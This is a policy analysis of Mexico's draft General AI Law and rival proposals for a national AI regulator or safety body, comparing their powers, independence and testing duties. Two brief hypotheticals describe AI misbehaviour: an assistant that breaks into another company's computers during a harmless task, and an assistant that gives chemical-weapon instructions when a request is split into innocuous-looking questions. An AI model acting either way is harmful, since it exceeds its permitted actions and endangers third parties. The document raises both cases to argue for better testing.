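The Senate draft would sort AI systems by the harm they could do, ban certain uses, and punish breaches with penalties from a reprimand to prison. The Senate AI commission has written it as a general law, although Congress has not yet amended Article 73 to make clear that it can pass one. The fullest descriptions of the April text are Mexico News Daily's *Mexico gears up to regulate AI, with prison sentences for wrongful uses*, an article in El Cronista and a long commentary, Saptiva's *Mexico's General AI Law, explained* (2026). None of them gives article numbers, the size of the fines or the length of the prison terms. Saptiva is a Mexican AI infrastructure company with a stake in the outcome. It built a language model with the federal government and wants the law to favour infrastructure certified in Mexico.

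### How the commission wrote it

The commission first held six thematic roundtables in 2024 and 2025, then published a consolidated report on them, which CMS lists among the few reference documents on AI in Mexico. In October 2025, Senator Zapata Bello said the law would divide powers and responsibilities among the federation, the states and the municipalities, according to *From Data to Principles* (Garduño, 2025).

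Mexico News Daily reports that, according to the commission, the draft took 16 months and involved 72 specialists from universities, companies, government and human rights organisations. El Cronista and Saptiva give ten months. The longer figure may include the first roundtables, since 16 months before April 2026 was December 2024, early in the current Senate's term.

Zapata has described the law as an "essential, elementary and basic" framework, with the national AI strategy in a separate document, according to Vocero. The April text is much more ambitious and would create a National AI Authority, a certification system, a development fund and new penalties. The commission's plan for its second year included studying the constitutional route to a general law, Vocero reported, so the commission knew that its power to legislate was in doubt.

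### Has anyone formally presented it?

Reports from the spring differ on whether the draft had been presented as an initiative. El Cronista wrote that the Senate had presented it, and Saptiva described an initiative signed by six parties and already at the committee report stage. Mexico News Daily wrote that senators would present the bill after an initial period of discussion. On 21 April, PYMNTS's *Mexico Moves Toward AI Rules That Could Put Violators Behind Bars* (2026) described the Senate as still drafting it.

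Later events fit the second version better. The Senate was preparing a dictamen in July, according to Calibre800's *COMO REGULAR LA IA??* (2026), but the text was still in development in October. By early December, there were still no reports that it had been formally presented.

A dictamen has to respond to an initiative, and the commission already has one from Senator Karina Ruiz. She presented her own national AI law on 11 February 2026, and the Senate referred it jointly to the AI commission and the legislative studies committee, according to the law firm Basham. Mexican committees can rewrite the bills they receive, so the commission could put much of its own text into a dictamen on Ruiz's bill, though nobody has reported a plan to do so.

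If Saptiva is right that senators from six parties signed the draft, their support would help it. Zapata belongs to the PRI, a small opposition party, and cannot get a bill to a vote without Morena. But a senator's signature does not commit the party's leaders to scheduling a debate.

No revised version had been reported by early December either. Between April and December the commission collected comments, and the timetable changed when President Sheinbaum announced the 2027 forums. In the El Financiero column *Inteligencia artificial*, López Martínez (2026) welcomed the forums as an opportunity to build a legal response. The forums also give the government a reason to ask for a different text, so the April version may change a great deal before any vote.

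### Risk levels

The draft classifies AI systems by their setting of use and the harm they could cause, regardless of their technology. According to Saptiva, a system is high-risk if it could harm human rights, national security, democratic stability, public health, the environment or the national economy. High-risk systems would need registration, an impact assessment, certification, audits and "meaningful human oversight". Systems with limited risk, or for personal use, would only have to follow basic principles of safety, transparency and non-discrimination.

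These duties would fill some of the gaps in current law. If credit scoring counted as high-risk, a lender would have to assess its model's impact, and auditors could ask for technical information about it. The Zacatecas prosecutor's office would probably need an assessment for its case-ranking system too, because choosing which crimes to pursue affects victims' rights.

The definition of high risk is so broad that many companies could not tell whether it covers them. For example, a supermarket chain's stock-ordering software might qualify because it could affect the national economy if it failed in every branch at once. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach but adds a list of high-risk uses that companies can check, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

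Saptiva defends the broad definition because it would still apply to models built with techniques not yet invented. It expects the implementing regulations to settle details such as what counts as high-risk and how much human oversight is enough, and it allows six months for drafting them. In Mexico the president issues such regulations, so Congress would be leaving the executive to decide which companies have the heaviest duties.

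### Prohibited uses

The draft's clearest bans concern sexual deepfakes. Mexico News Daily reports that it would prohibit creating or sharing one without the consent of the person depicted, and that consent would never be valid for a minor. The ban on creating them would close a gap in the Federal Criminal Code, which does not clearly cover someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult but never shares it.

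The draft would also ban the manipulation of images, audio or video to humiliate, harass, extort or commit violence against a woman. It would ban deliberately automating hate and smear campaigns, as well as AI systems "primarily intended" to help people harass or stalk others online.

That last ban would rarely affect the developer of a general image generator, because most of its customers use the tool for other things. But El Cronista reports a broader rule against practices that cause serious harm to women or girls, intentionally or as a foreseeable result of their design. Developers know that some people will use image generators to undress women in photographs, so a company that released one without filters could itself break the law. This would be a major change, because existing remedies do not apply to the tool's developer.

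Accounts differ on which autonomous systems the draft would ban. Mexico News Daily and Saptiva describe a ban on lethal systems that work without human input or oversight, which suggests weapons. El Cronista describes a ban on operating autonomous systems "capable of causing serious harm" to people. Under that wording, a driverless taxi could be illegal even if it were safer than a human driver, because any car can kill someone. The commission should use the narrower wording and regulate vehicles and industrial robots under the high-risk rules.

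### Labelling and neurorights

The draft would set basic transparency rules, because people often cannot tell whether AI has altered what they see online. It is unclear from accounts of the draft who would have to label an AI-made video. A developer can build an invisible marker into every file its tool produces. A user can add a visible caption, but the next person to share the video can crop it out. A rule that applied only to users would miss most deliberate fakes, since people who want to deceive others will not label their work.

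The draft also recognises "neurorights". El Cronista reports that it defines them as rights that protect personal identity, mental privacy, cognitive integrity and freedom of thought against AI systems or neurotechnologies that could interfere with mental processes. They would apply, for example, to a company that sold headsets to measure office workers' concentration.

Chile protected neurorights before the Mexican draft proposed them, although El Cronista says they would set a precedent in Latin America. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. That case was about data from a device worn on the head. "Cognitive integrity" in the Mexican draft could cover much more, for instance a video app that learns what keeps a teenager watching,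 unless the law limits what counts as interference.

### Three grades of infraction

The draft divides infractions into minor, serious and very serious. The table follows Saptiva's account of the text.

| Grade | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Handing over non-essential information late; failing to make small updates to technical records | A minor administrative penalty |
| Serious | Using a system without the required certificate; skipping a compulsory impact assessment; refusing to give auditors technical information; manipulating records or logs | A fine and corrective measures |
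| Very serious | Sexual deepfakes without consent; deliberate electoral manipulation; mass surveillance without a court order; lethal autonomous systems without human oversight; fraud, impersonation and deliberate malware | Criminal consequences, including prison |

El Cronista adds that penalties could include temporary or permanent suspension and the permanent closure of a platform or service. A permanent suspension would probably worry a large technology company more than a fine. If the maximum fine were close to the maximum in the private-sector data protection law, about 37.5 million pesos, it would be negligible for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

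The National AI Authority could not send anyone to prison; prosecutors would have to bring a criminal case. The Constitution requires criminal offences to be defined exactly, so wording precise enough for a fine may be too loose for a prison sentence. The bans on sexual deepfakes could probably be made precise enough, but the offence of manipulation is much harder to define.

The draft punishes people who misuse AI more severely than companies that conceal its faults. Someone who makes a single sexual deepfake could go to prison, while a developer that alters its logs before an audit commits only a serious infraction, even if the logs recorded its model giving users instructions for making a weapon. This seems too lenient, because auditors cannot assess a system from falsified records.

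### Duties for states, municipalities and schools

The duties El Cronista reports for state and municipal governments are modest. All federal, state and municipal bodies would have to train their staff in the ethical use of AI. Schools would have to teach human rights, neurorights, cybersecurity and digital governance.

Training would help a municipal employee notice when a benefits model gives absurd results, but someone also needs the power to order the municipality to stop using it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the National AI Authority, a state body or the municipality itself would have that power. A general law is supposed to settle this question, which is the main reason to choose one over a federal law.

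### Frontier models, testing and incidents

Mexico News Daily, El Cronista and Saptiva do not mention any rule specifically for general-purpose or frontier models, any duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or any duty to report serious incidents. Current law has no such rules.

The draft's approach to risk makes such a gap likely. It classifies systems by use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model can write a bedtime story, screen job applicants and search for flaws in a bank's software. The EU met this problem while negotiating its AI Act. The first proposal, from 2021, classified systems by their intended purpose, and legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This is evidence against Saptiva's claim that a law based on effects will not go out of date.

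The broad definition of high risk could partly make up for this. A model that helps people create a pathogen threatens public health and national security wherever they use it, so the implementing regulations could classify it as high-risk. Its developer would then need an impact assessment and a certificate. But an ordinary impact assessment covers how a known use affects people. To test for dangerous abilities, biologists and security experts have to try to get harmful help from the model, which requires different skills and much more access to it. Unless the law or its regulations require such tests, a dangerous model could get a certificate.

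The closest provision to incident reporting in the accounts of the draft is the National AI Authority's duty to publish an annual report on emerging risks. A yearly report can describe trends, but it is far too slow for responding to a fault that thousands of companies share. If developers had no duty to report incidents, the Authority would also have to learn about them from newspapers or voluntary reports.

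### Example: a foreign company's assistant

The accounts also do not describe how the draft would treat developers based abroad, although many of the most popular AI models come from foreign companies. Mexico's strength is in hardware, and it exported computer servers worth 82.9 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, according to López Martínez. But building servers gives a country no control over the models that run on them.

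Suppose a California company with no office in Mexico offers a general-purpose assistant to anyone there through an app. For ordinary uses, such as drafting letters, the company would probably have to meet only the basic principles of safety, transparency and non-discrimination, though it might also have to label images the assistant makes. It would not need registration or a certificate, even with ten million Mexican users, unless the regulations classified the assistant itself as high-risk.

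A private hospital in Oaxaca then connects the assistant to the system that decides which patients a doctor sees first. This use is almost certainly high-risk, because a mistake could delay treatment for someone having a heart attack. The hospital can explain how its nurses check the results, but it does not know how the developer trained the model and cannot predict when an update will change the model's answers.

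If auditors ask for that information and the developer refuses, somebody has committed a serious infraction, but it is unclear from the accounts how the draft divides duties between developers and the organisations that use their systems. The hospital would be easier to fine because it has an address and a licence in Mexico, but fining it would punish the party with less control over the fault. López-Portillo wants the law to assign responsibility and avoid legal gaps. A sensible division would make the developer responsible for the model and its documentation, and the hospital responsible for its decision to use the model and its supervision of the results.

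Other breaches would depend on who did what:

- A user makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague. The user could face prison. The company could also be liable if such images were a foreseeable result of the assistant's design.
- A political consultant uses the assistant to fake a candidate's confession. The consultant would be the main suspect, because the offence requires deliberate manipulation.
- The assistant breaks into another company's computers while carrying out a harmless task. Nobody acted deliberately, so the ban on malware may not apply. Unless the draft contains a reporting duty that the accounts leave out, the developer would not have to tell any Mexican authority.

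The law would be hardest to enforce against the developer, because Mexican officials would have to notify a company abroad and collect a fine from it, which can take years if the company resists. Tax law offers a better model, with two rules that an AI law could copy. Foreign digital services that sell to people in Mexico must register for value added tax and name a legal representative in the country, and since 2021 the tax authority has been able to order telecoms companies to block services that don't comply. Blocking would be a last resort, though, because it would also cut off every hospital and school that relied on the assistant.

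The USMCA bars its three member countries from requiring access to a company's source code as a condition for selling its software, but it allows regulators to obtain the code for a specific investigation or inspection. Mexico should therefore be able to obtain code when auditing a suspected fault, but it would probably breach the agreement if it required every foreign developer to hand over code to get a certificate. It could avoid the problem by basing certification on test results.

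### "Cognitive manipulation" and political speech

Critics object most to the offence of manipulation. According to PYMNTS, it covers anyone who deliberately uses AI to manipulate people's thinking, politics, elections or society, either for an unlawful purpose or in a way that conflicts with democratic principles. Víctor Ruiz, head of the cybersecurity firm SILIKN, said authorities could interpret terms such as "cognitive manipulation" broadly if the law did not define them precisely, Mexico News Daily reports. Experts raised the same concern about the term "information risks".

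Zapata replied on the social network X that the draft "does not censor opinions or criticism" and does not penalize people for expressing themselves. He also argued that it does not punish political communication that respects the law and democratic principles. Saptiva quotes a clause in the draft to this effect, which excludes political communication, advertising and the spread of ideas if they are "carried out in accordance with the law and democratic principles".

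The clause shows that the drafters wanted to protect political speech, but it gives less protection than Zapata suggests. The offence punishes manipulation that contradicts democratic principles, and the clause protects communication that respects them. Both depend on the phrase "democratic principles", which is undefined. If a prosecutor believes that a video violates those principles, the clause does not protect the person who made it.

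A campaign might use AI to write 200,000 personal messages telling pensioners that a rival will cut their pensions. The rival once voted for a smaller increase, so the claim is exaggerated but has some basis. Campaigns have long frightened voters this way, and AI makes it cheaper and more personal. Officials could disagree about whether the messages are cognitive manipulation or ordinary politics.

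The arrests of content creators in San Luis Potosí, under equally vague AI offences, show that this danger is real. A national offence could do the same damage in all 32 jurisdictions, even if judges acquitted most of the accused, because an arrest is enough to discourage others from joking about a governor.

The commission could solve much of the problem by naming the conduct it wants to stop, such as faking a candidate's voice convincingly enough to fool voters, giving people a false election date, or posing as local residents through thousands of fake accounts. Prosecutors could prove each of these with evidence, and no judge would have to decide which opinions are democratic. A narrower offence would miss some new forms of manipulation, but Congress could add those later.

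The ban on automated smear campaigns needs similar care, even though online attacks on women in politics are a serious problem. In 2025 the Electoral Tribunal upheld penalties against a woman in Sonora who had written on X that a deputy owed her candidacy to her husband. She had to publish an apology daily for 30 days. If officials treat one sarcastic post as violence against a female politician, they could also treat a critic's scheduled posts as an automated smear campaign.

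### Small firms

The draft's heaviest duties depend on a system's risk, not the company's size. A three-person start-up that sells clinics software for reading skin photographs would therefore need the same registration, assessment, certificate and audits as a multinational. This makes sense for patients, since a missed melanoma is just as dangerous whoever wrote the software. But the start-up may have to hire its first lawyers and compliance staff, which the multinational already has.

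The draft tries to reduce the burden by helping small firms adopt AI and by offering tax incentives, credit and guarantee funds, El Cronista reports. It also includes a regulatory sandbox where companies could test systems under the regulator's temporary supervision. Small paperwork errors would count only as minor infractions. The tax incentives may not survive in their present form, because tax bills must start in the Chamber of Deputies and this one comes from the Senate.

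Delay in setting up the National AI Authority could hurt small firms more than the law's duties would. Saptiva, which reports that the draft allows 30 months for this, asks for 12. If the certification duty took effect before the Authority could issue certificates, a start-up could neither comply nor sell its product legally. Each duty should take effect only when the body that administers it is ready.

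A well-run certification scheme could also help small companies. López Martínez wants national legislation to include a clear way to show that an application can operate safely. A hospital might trust a start-up it has never heard of if the start-up had an official certificate, whereas it would buy from a famous company without one.

Saptiva's proposed safe harbour would help a different group by giving companies that use infrastructure certified under Mexican jurisdiction a preferred route to compliance. Saptiva argues that regulated companies will otherwise have an incentive to host their systems abroad. But a server's location is little evidence of whether the model running on it is safe. The proposal would also bring business to Saptiva and put pressure on start-ups that rent cheaper computing from foreign providers.

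### The Academy's 58 proposals

The Mexican Academy of Communication (AMDC) has given the Senate the largest reported set of comments. Its president, Lidia Camacho, announced on 24 November 2026 that the Academy had made 58 proposals on a Senate AI bill, most likely the commission's draft. Twelve academics reviewed the text with support from the Academy's legal advisory council, according to Quadratín.

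The report does not describe the proposals or record whether the commission accepted any. In 2026 the Academy also took public positions on freedom of expression and the murder of journalists, and it advised the telecommunications regulator on protecting audiences' rights and editorial freedom. Given these interests, at least one of the 58 proposals probably dealt with the offence of manipulation.

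The Academy also joined the discussions on the separate bill that deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez are preparing. If the senators do not adopt the Academy's proposals, it can press for them again in the Chamber of Deputies, which would also have to approve the Senate's text.

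## What kinds of national AI body have been proposed for Mexico?

Legislators and outside advisers have proposed at least ten national AI bodies for Mexico in recent years. Most would promote AI, coordinate ministries or regulate companies. The closest to an AI safety institute is an audit platform proposed in a Morena bill of April 2025. It would test models before use, but mainly for discrimination. None of the bodies that legislators have described in detail would have the main task of finding out whether an advanced model could help someone cause a disaster.

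The table compares the seven most detailed designs. Several of them create more than one body.

| Proposal | Legal form | Mandate | Binding powers | Independence | Funding | Would it test models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British-funded report | Agency led from the Office of the President | Promote digital technology and coordinate ministries | Coordination of federal bodies | Low, because it works beside the president | Public and private investment in AI generally | Not among its reported tasks |
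| PRI bill, October 2023 | Decentralised body | Write an AI strategy and promote AI | Recommendations | Low, because the president chairs the board | Federal budget, fees and donations | Not among its reported tasks |
| Morena bill, April 2025 | Decentralised council with an audit platform | Advise the government; audit data and models | Assessment before a high-risk system can register | Medium, with five-year terms but unpaid members | Federal transfers, donations and fees | Yes, mostly for bias and explainability |
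| Green Party bill, September 2025 | Unit inside ATDT | Regulate AI | Certification, audits, fines and suspensions | Low, because it belongs to ATDT | No separate source | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Green Party bill, December 2025 | National agency with a deconcentrated centre | Control AI and promote it | Authorisation before sale | Unclear, because its rules conflict | None in the articles that create it | Yes, but without a stated method |
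| Morena bill, February 2026 | Agency under SECIHTI | Coordinate policy and regulate AI | Binding opinions for federal bodies and general rules for companies | Low, because SECIHTI coordinates it | No budget clause | It would classify systems by risk, with no duty to test them |
| Senate draft, April 2026 | Authority linked to ATDT | Policy, certification and sanctions | Certificates and penalties | Depends on the link to ATDT | A development fund for AI | No reported duty to test for dangerous abilities |

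### Agencies to promote AI

A report funded by the British embassy recommended an agency that, according to Energía a Debate, would deal with digital development, innovation and emerging technologies, including AI, robotics, blockchain and the metaverse. Its head would work in the Office of the President and be able to coordinate the federal ministries.

That position would help with coordination, because a minister is more likely to answer a request from the president's office, but it would make criticising the president's projects harder. The report proposed leaving most supervision to existing bodies and strengthening several of them, including IFT, COFECE and INAI. Congress has since abolished all three, and ATDT has taken on much of the digital coordination that the report recommended.

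The agency in the October 2023 bill would also have promoted AI. Jaime Bueno Zertuche, a PRI deputy, sponsored the bill, and Efekto10's *Proponen conformar la Agencia Mexicana para el Desarrollo y Aplicación* (2023) described the agency as a coordinating body for government, universities and scientists. According to Flores, it would have been a decentralised body with technical and managerial autonomy, and the president would have chaired its board of 14, which would have included representatives of several ministries. The board would have set policy, approved the agency's programmes and issued recommendations.

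The agency's aims included expanding Mexico's capabilities in education, industry, science and technology, helping companies compete, and strengthening national sovereignty. These aims closely follow those in the 2010 law that created the Mexican Space Agency, with AI in place of space. Mexico set up the space agency to build an industry it barely had, so its law was a poor model for supervising products that millions of people already use. The 2023 bill added oversight of the responsible use of AI, but Flores describes no power to inspect a company or stop a system.

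### A council and an audit platform

The April 2025 bill contains the most developed plan for testing. Its lead sponsor was Gabriela Jiménez, the Morena deputy who proposed the constitutional amendment on AI in August 2026. If that amendment passes, her bill is an obvious source for the general law that would follow.

The text in the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), the Chamber of Deputies' official bulletin, would create two linked bodies. The first is a National AI Council, a decentralised body outside any ministry's sector. It would advise the government, propose technical criteria and publish an annual report, but its opinions would not be binding. Its members would come from the federal government, universities, companies, civil society and Indigenous peoples, among others. They would serve unpaid five-year terms, renewable once, and would have to meet at least twice a year.

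The second body, the National Algorithmic Audit Platform, would do the technical work. It would have these functions:

- audit the data that developers use to train models, looking for bias and for groups that the data leave out;
- evaluate models with measures of fairness, explainability and traceability;
- publish its reports and give each system a risk label;
- check systems before they enter a national register;
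- receive complaints about unjustified, opaque or discriminatory automated decisions.

The platform would have to assess every high-risk system before its operator could register it. The register would also include systems developed by public bodies, whatever their risk. ATDT's customs model would therefore go through an outside technical review, which no authority is responsible for today.

The platform could not fine anyone. Its reports would serve as evidence for the authorities that already regulate each sector, such as Profeco for consumer products. This would separate testing from punishment, but less completely than a voluntary scheme would, because developers would know that the findings could be used in a case against them.

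The bill is weakest where no existing authority clearly covers a system. It lists several ministries, the human rights commission, Profeco, SECIHTI and the state governments as competent authorities, and leaves sanctions to whichever has jurisdiction. A hospital's diagnostic software would fall under the health authorities, but a general-purpose model that writes software and gives legal advice could fall under several authorities or none. The bill also requires organisations that offer services through AI to report incidents to "the corresponding authority", so a company with an urgent problem would first have to work out which authority that is.

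The platform would also be less independent than its "technical and operational autonomy" suggests. The council would appoint its technical director and write the rules for its budget. Technology companies would have representatives on the council, so businesses whose systems the platform audits would help choose its director. The council could also earn money from consultancy and expert reports, and the articles on its finances do not stop it from taking fees from a company under review. Congress could fix both problems by giving the platform its own budget line and barring council members with an interest in an audit from decisions about that audit.

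Parts of the bill are carelessly drafted. Article 9 lets the president create the council by regulation, but Article 10 creates it by law. The bill uses the current name of the Ministry of Anti-Corruption in one article and its old name, the Ministry of Public Administration, in several others. A committee could correct these mistakes quickly, but they suggest that nobody had yet thought hard about how the council would work.

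### A regulator inside ATDT

Óscar Bautista Villegas, a Green Party deputy, proposed a single regulator in a bill published in the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025) on 17 September. The bill's articles would create a specialised AI unit inside ATDT with powers to regulate, supervise, audit and punish, but its explanatory statement describes an AI Authority under the Ministry of Anti-Corruption. Congress would enact the articles, so the regulator would go to ATDT. The difference matters because ATDT builds AI systems for the government, while the Ministry of Anti-Corruption supervises personal data.

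Under the articles, high-risk systems would have to undergo audits and tests in a controlled environment and obtain the unit's certificate before use. The unit would define benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) for accuracy, fairness and security. These requirements go further than the Morena platform, whose assessment leads only to a report and a place in the register.

The list of high-risk uses covers areas such as biometric identification, essential infrastructure, access to essential services and law enforcement. It would include many of the systems whose bad decisions can ruin a person's life. Virtual assistants, however, are named as an example of moderate risk, a category that needs no certificate. The explanatory statement discusses ChatGPT and Grok as some of the most powerful systems of the day, yet the articles would probably exempt such products from the strictest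 tests.

The unit could fine companies between 1 and 15 per cent of "annual income or profits generated by the infraction". That phrase is ambiguous. Suppose a bank earns 100 billion pesos a year and made 2 million from an illegal credit model. The maximum fine would be 15 billion pesos if the percentage applies to the bank's annual income, and 300,000 if it applies to its gain from the breach. The larger fine might threaten the bank's survival, while the smaller one would be a minor expense.

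Placing the regulator inside ATDT would create a conflict of interest over the government's own systems. If ATDT built a tool to decide who qualifies for an essential service, a unit of ATDT would certify it. The bill promises the unit technical, operational and managerial autonomy, but it gives the unit's head no fixed term and sets no rules on dismissal, which is too little protection for an official who refuses to certify the agency's flagship project.

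The bill creates a second unit, in the Ministry of Anti-Corruption, to supervise personal data in AI systems. It too could impose fines and suspensions. A lender that trained a biased model on data it had no right to use might face two investigations with different procedures, and the bill does not determine which would go first.

The timetable is another problem. The law would take effect the day after publication. ATDT would have 180 days from then to create the unit, and the unit would have the same 180 days to issue its certification rules. If ATDT used all the time allowed, the unit would open on the day its first rules were due, and until then companies would need a certificate that nobody could issue.

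### An agency under the science ministry

Senator Karina Ruiz's bill of February 2026 would create a Regulatory Agency for the Development, Use and Application of AI under SECIHTI. Her explanatory statement cites the British-funded report and repeats almost word for word its argument for an agency of digital development, although the report proposed that agency to promote technology.

Under the bill Ruiz presented, the agency's strongest power would be to issue binding technical opinions when a federal ministry or agency wants to adopt, buy or operate an AI system. Since the agency would belong to SECIHTI, it could object to a system built by ATDT without criticising its own parent body, which is an advantage over the Green Party's design. That advantage would be smaller for AI projects that SECIHTI itself funds or runs.

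The agency could also write general rules for companies, classify systems by risk and investigate complaints. Its power over a company that ignored it is much less clear. The bill lists penalties ranging from a reprimand to closing a platform, but does not specify who would impose them. One infraction is disobeying the agency's preventive or corrective measures, which implies that the agency could issue orders, but its listed functions do not include that power.

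Two other infractions in Ruiz's bill refer to rules that the bill does not contain. A company could be punished for using a system without the certification or registration "required in this law", or for using a high-risk system without authorisation, but the bill sets no procedure for obtaining any of these. A company punished for either infraction would therefore have a strong defence. The Senate commission's draft, published two months later, has a certification system and a similar range of penalties, so the two texts may share an earlier source.

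In its *Legislative Alert* (2026), the law firm Basham rated the bill's chances of passing in its original form as medium to low. The firm expected the new agency's binding powers and cost to lead to a long debate and substantial changes. The bill would give the government 180 days to open the agency and contains no clause on how to pay for it.

### Approval before sale

A Green Party bill from the Senate proposes the most sweeping power. *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra Mena, 2025) would ban the sale of any AI system until a competent federal body or a new National Centre for AI and Technology had evaluated and authorised it, with no exception for low-risk products. The bill's list of commercial AI products includes smart televisions, kitchen appliances and phones, so manufacturers would apparently need authorisation to sell these too.

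Under the bill, a National AI Agency would be the highest authority, and the Centre would assist it. A council would consist of five federal officials, including the heads of ATDT and Profeco, and one representative from each state, who would need a degree in law or computing. The Centre would form a committee of technical experts to conduct annual evaluations. A Green Party bill of December 2024 had already combined a council with a centre.

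Guerra Mena proposes making the Centre a deconcentrated body so that it will have "full autonomy" and can elect its own representatives. But that legal form conflicts with the goal of autonomy because it would leave the Centre inside a ministry.

The committee would evaluate AI products, or companies that use AI, every year. According to an Amazon Web Services study cited by Ruiz, 495,000 companies in Mexico began using AI in a single year. Evaluating only those companies annually would require almost 2,000 evaluations every working day. The committee would have to ignore most companies or approve them without examining them, and either would make the few approvals that matter less reliable.

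The Centre would also have to promote the industry it licenses. Its tasks include running publicity campaigns and encouraging new technology companies, and one of the law's stated aims is to eliminate misinformation that could "defame" new technologies. A licensing body needs to take bad news about a product seriously, and this aim would push its staff to treat some of that news as a public relations problem.

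Even so, the bill covers dangerous capabilities more than most bills do. Its high-risk list includes AI that designs new chemical compounds, helps alter the human genome or decrypts information. It also bans systems that surpass human reasoning, but only if their purpose is unlawful or fraudulent gain, so the ban would not cover such a system built with good intentions but poor controls.

### The Senate's National AI Authority

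The National AI Authority in the Senate draft would lead AI policy, run certification and handle sanctions, roles that several earlier bills had divided. The draft also provides for an advisory council, an observatory to track AI developments, and a development fund.

This structure is plausible for a country with few specialists, because one office could learn from every case. But its tasks could conflict. If the Authority also controlled the fund, it might have to decide whether to suspend a start-up it had financed the year before, and suspending it would mean admitting that it had chosen badly. Congress could avoid this by giving the fund to the economy ministry or a development bank and leaving the Authority to judge whether products work safely.

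The link to ATDT matters even more, because an ordinary ATDT unit would have the same conflict of interest as the Green Party's regulator. A decentralised body in ATDT's sector would be more independent of the agency. The easiest way to protect the Authority without moving it would be to copy the telecommunications commission (CRT), whose members need the Senate's approval.

The observatory and the advisory council could help the Authority notice new dangers, but neither can replace a laboratory. An observatory can collect foreign test results and follow reported failures, but someone has to test a new model directly to find out whether it gives dangerous help when asked in Spanish or Nahuatl.

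### Bodies beyond the president's control

Few proposals would create an AI body that an ordinary law could not change or abolish. A PAN bill of February 2025 would do so by writing a National Agency for AI and Cybersecurity into Article 6 of the Constitution, which deals with information and access to technology.

A body can be written into the Constitution without being autonomous. Article 6 also provides for a public broadcaster, which is a decentralised body, and the Green Party's September bill cites it as a precedent for a specialised AI supervisor. The agency's independence would depend on who appointed its leaders, how long they served and who could dismiss them.

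The PAN's proposal was badly timed, because Article 6 was also the constitutional basis of INAI, which the governing majority had voted to abolish less than three months earlier. Legislators who had just removed one specialised body from that article were unlikely to add another at the opposition's request. The idea of combining AI with cybersecurity deserves more attention than it has received, because both fields employ people who attack systems to find their faults before criminals do.

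In November 2026, José Ramón López-Portillo called for an independent body to coordinate, supervise and regulate AI. His proposal leaves more room for compromise, because Congress could meet much of it by creating a decentralised body whose head the Senate confirms for a fixed term.

ANIA, which had years of experience to offer, asked only for a permanent advisory role. Outside advisers can criticise the government freely, but they can use only the information that companies and ministries agree to give them.

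Funding may constrain all these bodies more than their legal form does. The 2023 agency and the 2025 council could have received federal funds, donations and fees, but the September 2025 and February 2026 bills create regulators without a separate source of income. Mexican bills often leave out funding, partly because a visible cost gives the finance ministry a reason to object. But the federal budget law requires committees to assess a bill's budgetary impact when they write the dictamen. A regulator that starts without new money will have to borrow staff from the ministry it is supposed to supervise.

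### Sorting the proposals

Most of the bodies have several functions, so the next table sorts them by their main one. The table omits the PAN's agency because the agency's name fits more than one category.

| Main function | Proposed bodies |
|---|---|
| Promotion | The agency in the British-funded report; the 2023 agency for AI development |
| Coordination and advice | ANIA as a permanent advisory body; the National AI Council of April 2025 |
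| Regulation | The unit inside ATDT; the agency and centre of December 2025; the agency under SECIHTI; the National AI Authority; López-Portillo's independent body |
| Technical safety | The Algorithmic Audit Platform of April 2025, in part |

Legislators' aims for a national AI body have changed over time. In 2023 they were discussing an agency to help Mexico catch up with other countries. From late 2025, the main bills would give the new bodies power over companies, though nearly every proposed regulator would also have to encourage innovation, research or training.

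Few of the proposals are for a technical safety body. The audit platform fits the broad definition of an AI safety agency if biased decisions about loans, jobs or benefits count as serious harm, as they should. It is not an AI safety institute, because its listed tests do not cover dangerous abilities in advanced models. None of the detailed proposals would create a body whose main task is testing for those abilities. An academic or a contributor to a researchers' forum may have suggested one, but the idea has not visibly influenced these proposals.

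The gap exists partly because Mexican legislators hear from people whom AI has already harmed, such as women whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes, actors whose voices companies have cloned and workers whom an algorithm has penalised. Future risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, have no victims yet to complain to them. Mexico also has no developers of frontier models, so a testing body may look like something that only the United States, Britain or China needs.

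### How each body would handle a dangerous model

Suppose a foreign company launches a general-purpose assistant in Mexico. It is polite, accurate and no more biased than its competitors. But if a user splits a request into a dozen harmless-looking questions, it gives workable instructions for making a banned chemical weapon. The company has missed the fault and no one in Mexico knows about it.

- **The 2023 agency** could invite the company to a forum and recommend good practices. Nothing in its reported powers would lead it to find the fault.
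- **The audit platform** would assess the assistant if it counted as high-risk. The bill defines high-risk systems as those capable of grave or irreversible consequences, so someone would have to know about the ability before the rule that required a test applied. The platform's listed measures would then look for unfairness and poor explanations.
- **The unit inside ATDT** would probably treat the product as a virtual assistant with moderate risk and let it go on sale without a certificate.
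- **The December 2025 centre** would have to authorise the assistant before sale, which gives it the best opportunity of all. Whether it used that opportunity would depend on its having chemists and a suitable test, and the article on authorisation requires neither.
- **The agency under SECIHTI** could write rules on such models and investigate a complaint. A complaint would come only after somebody had discovered the problem.
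- **The National AI Authority** could require a certificate if the regulations classified the assistant as high-risk. The accounts of the draft mention no test for this kind of ability.

Congress could change the April 2025 bill to catch the fault with fairly little redrafting. The bill already prohibits AI systems that help people develop chemical weapons and creates a platform that tests models, but the article on the platform's functions does not link the tests to the prohibition. Congress could add a duty to test the most capable general-purpose models for the prohibited abilities, whatever their risk label. The platform would then need experts in chemistry, biology and computer security, and enough access to the model to try those dozen questions in many different forms.

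## How do AI safety institutes and AI regulators work in other countries?

Most Mexican proposals would have one body make policy, support the industry and punish companies. Other governments more often separate these jobs. Britain and the United States each have a small technical unit that tests advanced models with the developers' consent and cannot fine anyone. The European Union and Spain have authorities that enforce a law, and Brazil plans to give that job to its data protection authority.

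### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government opened its institute in November 2023. The AI Security Institute has no founding statute and describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so in Mexican terms it is a unit of a ministry. A minister could close it or change its task without asking Parliament. It does have access to the top of government, though, as its two directors wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

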